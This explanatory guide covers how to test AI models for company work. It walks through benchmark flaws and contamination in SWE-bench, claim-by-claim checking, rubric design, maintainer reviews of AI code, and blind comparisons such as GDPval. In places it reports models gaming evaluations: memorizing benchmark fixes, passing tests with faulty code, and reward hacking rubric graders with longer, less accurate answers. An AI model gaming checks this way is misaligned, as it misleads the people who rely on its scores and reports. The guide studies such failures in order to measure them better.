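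Each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, comes from a real fault or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the description and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check the result. Because many of the problems were unfair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

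In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, to find out why, the company had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions, for example because a function did not have a particular name, which the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

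The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which were ones a model had struggled with. It still amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all of these required inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without it would score about 84%.

Models did have inside knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

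OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that score improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, but it did not estimate how many points of any model's score came from this exposure.

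OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken and human engineers marked 249, so OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Other tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete solutions. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low.

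The company's lawyers could make the same mistakes in their reference answers. A reference answer is too narrow if the memo loses marks for correctly saying "three months before the end of the year" instead of "30 September". It is too wide if the memo loses marks for leaving out insurance requirements that were not in the instructions.

Contamination is less likely with private contracts, but the company can cause it by sending the 200 cases to a supplier that wants to sell it a model, since the supplier can tune the model on them. The company should therefore keep the reference answers from suppliers and from the staff who write the instructions, and make sure that the provider doesn't train on submitted documents. NIST applies the same principle in a programme it launched in 2026, which tests volunteered models on unseen data (NIST, 2026). One sign of contamination is that a model can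 complete a test item from its opening words. Another is a lower score on new cases of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report such a drop for GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

### Why a public score seldom carries over

Even a public benchmark without broken or leaked items would not show how well a model handles the company's own contracts. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the benchmark is a law exam, questions about supplier contracts may not belong to that larger population.

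Benchmark names make this easy to overlook. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how common the gap is. Twenty-nine experts examined benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found a weakness in at least one area in nearly every paper. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, and when two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only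 moderate.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Among benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings often agreed as closely across different abilities as within one. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when they were for the same concept. One measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A weak correlation doesn't prove that either test is bad, since two researchers can reasonably mean different things by "bias", but it does mean that a buyer can't rely on a benchmark's name to know what it measures.

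### When a public benchmark is enough

Public benchmarks are a cheaper and larger alternative to a test of this kind, often with thousands of items. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents them as a common tool that can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026), the draft describes them as most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers that don't change over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

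A public benchmark is enough to draw up a shortlist. If the company has 30 models to consider, it can use recent scores on long documents to narrow them to three or four. Desai and colleagues found that a model that ranks high on one capability benchmark tends to rank high on others, which supports this approach. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes, and the best of the 30 could still miss one deadline in ten. Benchmarks are also of little use for a shortlist once all the good models have nearly the same score.

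Public scores may also be enough when mistakes do little harm, as with a tool that suggests titles for internal presentations. Some benchmarks resemble real work more closely than others. Professionals privately write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval, for example, but those tasks still do not include this company's contracts.

Building the company's own test takes less time than doing the job by hand. If a lawyer needs 45 minutes per contract, two lawyers will spend 300 hours on the reference answers, while having one lawyer read all 4,000 contracts would take 3,000 hours every year. The company can also reuse the answers to test another model, as long as they have stayed private and nobody has tuned anything on them. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed set of cases can be a more valid test than a larger one.

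A bad model takes even less work to reject. The company can put the 200 contracts in random order and begin with 20, for which the reference answers take 30 hours. If the model's memo on any of these misses a termination deadline, the model has failed. If none does, the company has to test the rest, because the pass mark applies to all 200.

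## Scoring correctness separately from presentation

The company now has 200 contracts, each with a reference answer and a model's memo. If a reviewer gave each memo a single mark out of ten, that mark would combine the accuracy of the dates, the completeness of the list and the quality of the writing, and nobody could tell afterwards why a memo got an eight. Automatic checks, claim-by-claim checking and rubrics avoid this problem, although wrong work can still get past each of them.

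### Automatic checks

In an automatic check, a program compares the output with a fixed standard. It can run code on test inputs, recalculate the totals in a spreadsheet or compare an answer with a reference answer. For the memos, it could extract the termination deadline and compare it with the lawyers' date. The check takes seconds, gives the same result every time and isn't affected by good prose.

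A check can reject correct work because it is too strict, as many hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified did, or accept wrong work because it covers too little. If the program only looks for the right date somewhere in the memo, it will pass a memo that mistakes the last day for giving notice for the day the contract ends. Such gaps are hard to spot even for people looking for them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, thin tests were the problem engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the figure from the AI-assisted review was only 4.1%.

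An evaluator can find some of these gaps by testing the check. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests for existing software and ran them twice, once on the working code and once after disabling the part they were meant to examine. Tests that pass both times are useless because they don't detect the disabled part. Similarly, the company can give its program a memo with a wrong date and see whether the program catches the error.

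Automatic checks need an answer that a program can recognise. A date is suitable, but a sentence explaining who pays for a repair is not, so somebody or something has to compare its meaning with the contract.

### Checking claim by claim

Since 2023, most research on the accuracy of long AI-written texts has split each text into single claims and checked them one at a time, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Suppose the company's model wrote this memo about an invented contract for lift maintenance:

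> Northgate Lifts maintains the twelve lifts at our head office and inspects each of them monthly. We pay its invoices within 30 days and give its engineers access to the machine rooms during working hours. The agreement runs until 31 December 2027 and renews for a further year unless we give written notice by 30 September 2027. Northgate carries liability insurance of $5 million.

The memo is short and clear, and it states the deadline and the consequence of missing it in a full sentence. A manager who had not read the contract might well give it nine out of ten.

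To check the memo, a reviewer first splits it into claims. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines this unit as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The memo's third sentence contains three claims: when the agreement ends, that it renews, and the last day for notice. The reviewer then looks up each claim in the contract and classifies it as supported, contradicted or not found.

| Claim in the memo | What the contract contains | Result |
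|---|---|---|
| Northgate maintains twelve lifts at head office | The same | Supported |
| It inspects each lift monthly | The same | Supported |
| The company pays within 30 days | The same | Supported |
| The company gives access during working hours | The same | Supported |
| The agreement runs until 31 December 2027 | The same | Supported |
| It renews for a year without notice | The same | Supported |
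| The last day for notice is 30 September 2027 | An amendment moved it to 31 August 2027 | Contradicted |
| Northgate carries $5 million of insurance | Nothing about insurance | Not found |

Six of the memo's eight claims are supported, so its factual precision (the share of claims that are supported) is 75%. The wrong notice date is a critical error because it is a month too late. The claim about insurance is material if it leads the company to go without its own cover.

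The table cannot show what the memo left out, so the reviewer also has to check the memo for each item in the reference answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls the share of those items that are covered factual recall. The lawyers had listed four obligations and deadlines: payment, access, the notice date, and a duty to report faults within five working days or pay for the repair. The memo covers payment and access correctly, gives the wrong notice date and omits the duty to report faults, so its recall is 50%. The omission is another material error.

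The reviewer has to search for passages that contradict a claim as well as for one that supports it. The main contract sets the notice date at 30 September, but the amendment, perhaps 20 pages later, changes it. A hurried reviewer who finds only the original clause will wrongly mark the 30 September claim as supported.

Precision is also easy to inflate. If the model had added 12 true but trivial claims, such as Northgate's address and the date of signature, precision would have risen from 75% to 90% (18 of 20), even though the deadline would still have been wrong. The company should count critical and material errors, and treat the percentage as secondary.

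Reviewers can miss some errors when they split a text into parts and check each one separately. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* points out that a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot capture order or grouping. Suppose the company's contract with Northgate lets it hire another firm only after it has reported a fault and given Northgate a chance to fix it. A memo that lists these three steps in the wrong order could pass every check and still lead a manager to break the contract.

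The method would also take about 53 hours for 200 memos, at eight claims per memo and two minutes per claim. The company can save some of this time by checking only claims about obligations and deadlines, but it would then miss invented claims about other things, such as the insurance.

### Software changes that passed their tests

Software projects use both automatic checks and expert judgment, which makes programming a good field for comparing the two. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but it takes effect only if it is accepted by a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

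METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 problems. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, and gave the main reason for any refusal. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. The main analysis covered changes that passed the automatic tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. That seems fair, since in a small check of failed changes, the tests wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 problems.

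The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers and accepted only about 68% of them, even though the projects had adopted them all years earlier. Maintainers have different tastes, and a project's standards can change. The maintainers rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so most of the rejected ones were close.

To avoid blaming the models for every rejection, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%, meaning that they accept the model's changes half as often as human changes that the projects had already adopted. Averaged over the five models, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes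 that passed the tests.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be anywhere from 42 to 62%. Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers rejecting good changes, but not for them accepting bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the model's changes were good.

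Accepting or rejecting a change is also an overall judgment, so the reasons for rejection are as informative as the acceptance rate. Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other rejected changes had passed the tests but broke something else or did not solve the problem. A user who needs a quick repair might accept the first kind of change, but nobody would want the others. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

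METR's *Research Update*, an earlier, smaller study, found a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff examined was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of these had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

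METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have removed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their normal automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. The gap also ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the overall gap of 24 points is not a reliable correction to a current model's test score.

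A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software faster. When reviewers rejected one, they gave no reason in 61% of cases and asked for a speed measurement in only 3%.

### Later models and FrontierCode

Raghavendra and colleagues also found a gap in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60 to 80% of the refactoring tasks, which involved reorganising code without changing what it does. The share of solutions that met all the essential rubric items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the model had left old code behind or reorganised only part of what it should have. On test-writing tasks, the gap was about 10 to 15 points. An AI grader applied the rubrics, so these figures are not directly comparable with the maintainers' decisions,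 but passing the tests still clearly overstated the quality of the work.

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark partly in response to METR's findings. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet for them to accept it, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

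One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text as a correct solution would have, so testing its output would not have revealed the fault. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would reach it. The maintainer had made this a blocker, judging it for a project that has to last for years. Someone who needed the program for one afternoon could reasonably disagree.

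In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The developers chose hard tasks, and the score is lower than the share of solutions that clear all the blockers, because an accepted solution can still lose points for style. The scores therefore don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the models' everyday work. Programs and AI graders applied the criteria, whereas METR used human decisions. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

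The new version supports METR's decision to include human work as a control. In 80% of its tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project had adopted, and its audits often found special cases that the adopted code didn't handle. Some of the human changes that METR's maintainers rejected may therefore have had real faults. An evaluator who uses last year's human work as the reference answer should check it first.

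### What a combined score would have hidden about AI reviewers

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it and list its weaknesses. Studies of AI reviewers had mostly compared their overall verdicts with people's, but human verdicts are unreliable. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, two committees judged the same papers separately, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. So in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had experts judge individual criticisms instead.

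Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. A well-argued complaint about missing error bars would be marked incorrect if the paper had them. The scientists rated significance, on a three-level scale, only for correct criticisms, and they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence only for those that were at least marginally significant.

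Kim and colleagues then calculated the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists had also chosen the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Incorrect or unclear | Correct, but less significant or poorly supported | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 7.7% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 26.2% | 60.0% |
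| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% | 30.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% | 31.7% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 20.9% | 42.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the composite, 60.0% to 48.2%, because it made fewer minor points, even though its share of incorrect or unclear criticisms was nearly twice as high. All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human. The composite doesn't show this because it counts a false accusation and a correct remark about a typo the same way, as criticisms that did not qualify. An editor who saw only the composite might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2's criticisms were more trustworthy.

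The difference matters more to some users than to others. Researchers reading a review of their own paper can dismiss a false criticism in a minute, so they may prefer the reviewer with more important points. An editor from another field may reject a sound paper because of a false criticism. The managers in the contract example are more like the editor.

The result for significance is also less certain than the result for correctness. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time but on significance only 59.9% of the time. Even the agreement on correctness is partly due to chance, since two people who each marked a random 87% of the criticisms as correct would agree on about 77%. The AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 on average. The limit may have led the AI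 reviewers to leave out minor points. It also means that, although a larger share of their criticisms were incorrect, they did not necessarily make more incorrect criticisms than the human reviewers.

Kim and colleagues attribute most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses. The AI reviewers had a limited grasp of the methods customary in a subfield, lost track of material across long papers and their supplements, and exaggerated minor issues. An evaluator could not have identified these weaknesses from overall marks.

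### Designing a rubric

A rubric can bring automatic checks, claims and matters of judgment together in one list. For the contract memos, the company could use this one:

| Item | If the memo fails it |
|---|---|
| The termination deadline matches the reference answer, including where the contract has none | Critical error |
| The payment terms match the reference answer | Material error |
| The memo contains every other obligation in the reference answer | Material error for each one missing |
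| The memo contains no obligation or right that is not in the contract | Material error for each one invented |
| The supplier's contact details are correct | Recorded only |
| The deadline is in the first paragraph | Presentation score |
| A manager can understand the memo without legal training | Presentation score |

Correctness and presentation have separate items, and no presentation score can make up for a wrong deadline. The lift memo is clearly written but fails because its notice date is wrong. Presentation still deserves a score, because a manager can miss a correct deadline if it appears on the fourth page of a memo.

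If the company added up all the scores instead, polish could outweigh errors, as it could in Ontario's points scheme for AI scribes. This can happen even when accuracy counts for half the total, as it does in *Trace2Eval* (2026), a method for scoring coding agents. With that weighting, an output that scored 60% for accuracy and 100% for everything else would get 80%, while one that scored 90% for accuracy and 60% for the rest would get only 75%. The company's deadline item prevents this because it is a blocker.

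Blockers can cover more than whether the result works. *sudo L7* (2026) has 1,287 criteria for 60 programming tasks, and 374 of them are blockers, which decide whether an attempt passes. More than half of the blockers are about something other than whether the code works. Criteria for truthful reporting, which check whether the agent describes its work honestly, are especially likely to be blockers (66 of 90). This makes sense for anyone who relies on an agent's report because they cannot examine the work.

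The wording of an item affects how reliably a reviewer can apply it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions for writing rubrics, which say that each item should cover exactly one aspect, refer to specifics of the case and not score the same behaviour twice. The item "The memo gives the correct deadline and explains how to give notice" covers two aspects, so a reviewer who finds the right date may tick it without noticing that the explanation is missing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 53,000 cases in which an AI grader had wrongly credited an answer. In 36% of these cases, the item had several parts and the answer met only some.

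The company should also test the rubric before using it. The developers of FrontierCode tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. They also had to write four solutions meant to score across the range. One of the company's lawyers could write a polished memo with a false deadline and a clumsy one with no errors. If the polished memo passes on correctness or the clumsy one fails, the rubric needs revising. For SWE Atlas, three experts examined every item, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed those that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

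### When a model learns to satisfy the list

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An AI grader decided which rubric items an answer met, and the model earned more reward for meeting more of them. With a weak grader, the model increasingly earned credit for items that stronger graders judged unmet. A better grader reduced this problem but exposed another in the rubrics themselves.

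The researchers had three leading AI models judge a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the better grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

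The likely explanation is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it can go wrong. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for items that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and 8.6% was for avoiding faults, including false statements. A model can satisfy most of the items that reward inclusion by writing more, and the trained model's answers did become longer and contain more incorrect claims. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports the same kind of trade-off in training, with some parts of the score falling while the total rose.

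Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not test the cause, for example by changing the weights. The judges in this comparison were all AI models, and their preference for the untrained model may partly reflect a bias against long answers. That preference is therefore weaker evidence than the fall in factual correctness.

The company is not training a model, but it tunes its instructions to the model, and a supplier that obtained the rubric could train on it. If one item were "The memo states a termination deadline", the easiest way to meet it every time would be to state a deadline for every contract, including those that have none. The company's rubric therefore requires the deadline to match the reference answer, and another item counts invented claims. A lawyer can look for faults that no item covers by comparing 20 of the memos with their contracts, without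 using the rubric. If the lawyer finds a serious fault, the company should add an item for it and test again on new contracts before approving the model.

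## Comparing AI work blind with human work

The rubric shows how many of the model's memos contain errors, but not whether the company's lawyers would have made fewer. Suppose the model misses one termination deadline in 200 memos and the lawyers miss two. The model fails the company's test, which allows no critical errors, yet using it would halve the number of missed deadlines. The company might have set a different pass mark if it had known its lawyers' error rate, so it makes sense to measure their work before testing the model.

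Many jobs, such as designing a sales presentation, have no single right answer to count errors against. For those, an evaluator can use a blind comparison. A reviewer sees two pieces of work on the same task, without knowing who or what produced them, and chooses the better one. A source's win rate is the share of comparisons in which reviewers prefer its work.

### Choosing the human baseline

A claim that a model is better than people depends on which people it was compared with and under what conditions. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. They recommend ways to design, carry out and report a baseline.

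The invented company has to make at least four choices, and each could tilt the result.

| Condition | The company's choice | How another choice could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lawyers who already handle its supplier contracts | Trainees would make the model look better |
| Time | 45 minutes per contract, as usual | Ten minutes would be too short to read the annexes |
| Tools | The usual software, without AI | Lawyers who used AI would turn the test into a comparison of two AI systems |
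| Pay | Normal salary, during working hours | A fixed fee per memo would reward speed |

The two lawyers who wrote the reference answers can't supply the baseline, because their memos would match the answers almost automatically. Other lawyers need 150 hours to write memos on all 200 contracts.

These choices suit the company because its alternative to the model is its own lawyers on an ordinary working day. Showing that a model surpasses the best specialists would require a stronger baseline, like the one in Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviewers. According to CMU, GPT-5.2's full reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The average reviewer would have been easier to match, and an editor who invites a reviewer doesn't know in advance who will be the best.

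### Running the comparison

The company gives the lawyers and the model the same contract and the same written instructions, including the length of the memo and the fact that its readers are not lawyers. If the lawyers know from experience that managers want the deadline in the first paragraph, the instructions should include that too. Otherwise the comparison partly measures which side had better information.

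An assistant then removes anything that shows where a memo came from, such as initials, file names and the author field in the document's properties, and puts all the memos into the same template. The assistant doesn't change the wording, because the company wants to test the memos as they were written.

For each pair, a computer decides at random which memo appears first. If the model's memo always came first, nobody could tell whether graders preferred it or preferred whichever memo they read first. AI graders can also favor what they read first.

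The reviewers should work in the occupation they are judging, which here means contract lawyers, preferably from another firm because colleagues may recognise each other's writing. They need the contract as well as the two memos. Managers can say which memo they find easier to follow, which is useful for the presentation score, but they can't judge which one is right.

Reviewers must also be able to call a tie, because if they have to choose between two equally good memos, their preference may depend only on the typeface. The company has to decide beforehand how to count ties. Suppose reviewers prefer the model's memo in 80 of the 200 pairs, prefer the lawyer's in 90 and call 30 ties.

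| Treatment of ties | Model | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 40% | 45% |
| Count wins and ties together | 55% | 60% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Leave ties out | 47.1% | 52.9% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its model was "as good as or better than a lawyer" in 55% of cases, even though the lawyers did better by every method in the table. The problem also arises with published scores. The public leaderboard for OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has one metric for wins and another for wins plus ties, as Epoch AI explains.

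Finally, reviewers record a reason for each preference and the worst error they found in each memo, using the company's definitions of critical and material errors. They should look for errors before they choose, because a reviewer who has already picked a favourite may treat its mistakes as minor.

### When reviewers recognise the AI

If style reveals the author, a comparison is not blind even with the names removed. The GDPval study removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The paper acknowledges that the expert graders might have been able to tell which model had produced a file.

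Graders who recognize the AI's work may score it too low or too high. A lawyer who fears for her job may mark down anything that looks AI-written, while another may assume that the AI has read every annex and check its memo less carefully.

An evaluator can test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess the source of each piece of work after they have recorded their preference. A 2024 study by Livaudais and Iourovitski, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, examined how accurately reviewers could tell AI-written and AI-assisted reviews of scientific papers from human ones, and whether knowing about AI assistance changed opinions of a review's quality.

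If the company's reviewers guessed at random, they would usually be right about 86 to 114 times in 200. With 140 correct guesses, they can clearly tell the memos apart some of the time, but they may not be doing it by style. If the model's memos really are worse, a reviewer may reason that the worse memo must come from the model. The company should therefore ask reviewers what prompted each guess. An answer like "lawyers don't write like this" is a sign that the blinding failed, while "it missed the amendment" is a judgment about quality.

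The company can't tell from guesses alone whether recognition changed the verdicts, because a reviewer may decide that a memo is better and then guess that a lawyer wrote it. To find out, the company can label the memos with their true source for a second, randomly chosen group of reviewers. If reviewers prefer the model's memo in 55% of pairs without labels and 40% with them, knowing the source lowers the model's win rate by 15 percentage points. Reviewers who only recognise the style probably have some of the same bias. If the labels make no difference, imperfect blinding matters much less.

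### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of protocol to an unusually wide range of jobs. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these they selected high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital, with each activity weighted by its frequency, importance and relevance. People in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

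Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. They had 14 years of experience on average and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task has a request, often with files, and a finished deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. At least three people reviewed every task, and the average was five.

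The blind comparison covered 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Experts from the relevant occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choice. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For each task, every model produced three deliverables and three experts graded each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

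Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result of the seven models tested. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as or better than the human one. A model equal to the professionals would score above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. For example, if two equally good professionals tied in 10% of their comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of the time.

Judging by the experts' reasons, Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions. GPT-5 lost more comparisons, mainly because of its formatting. When the researchers gave it a long instruction to check its files, most of it about layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. That improvement may be worth having for a client presentation. But a buyer who needed the contract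 memos and looked only at the overall win rate could have picked the model with better-looking files over the one with more accurate figures.

#### Agreement between graders

Pairs of experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half agreement. Assigning wins and losses by coin toss would give 50%, so the experts' agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Averaging nine comparisons per task reduces the effect of individual taste, but not the effect of a preference most experts share, such as one for attractive slides.

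OpenAI also built an AI grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only five points below the 71% agreement between experts. But tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the grader was 16 points above chance, about three quarters of the experts' 21. It agreed less with the experts when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers do not consider it a full substitute for human experts.

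#### How bad the losses were

The researchers also gave the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to other experts, who rated how serious the failures were.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing deliverables | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but the human's was better | 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | 26% |
| Catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong | 3% |
| Better than the human's after all | 23% |

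Catastrophic failures include a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud and an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5's win rate was 39%, it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If the shares in the table hold for all of those losses, just under 2% of its deliverables were catastrophic and up to 18% were unfit for use.

Those estimates omit errors in GPT-5's winning deliverables, because the experts rated only the losing ones. They also didn't rate the human deliverables on this scale, so the study can't show whether professionals make catastrophic mistakes less often. To compare risk, an evaluator has to record how severe the errors are in both deliverables of every pair.

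#### What the baseline leaves out

The human deliverable came from the kind of work the expert had based the task on, so the person who made it may have known things the request did not mention. This probably favoured the human deliverable, though experts considered 89% of the requests well specified.

The clear requests may also have made the models look better than they would in ordinary work, where employees often have to find out what their manager wants. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Models also won more often on tasks that take a person less than two hours than on longer ones. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing its unwritten habits.

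### Where models stand in late 2026

The 47.6% figure is out of date, since every model in that comparison now has successors. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and test AI, has published scores for five of these successors on the public GDPval tasks and on its own extended version.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
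| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Of the five models, Fable 5 scores lowest on the public tasks and highest on the extended version. If the extended tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, the order would have stayed the same. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks, which anyone can download, or the extended version may contain more of the work that Fable 5 does well. Either way, a buyer relying on the public scores would have ranked the models wrongly for the extended tasks.

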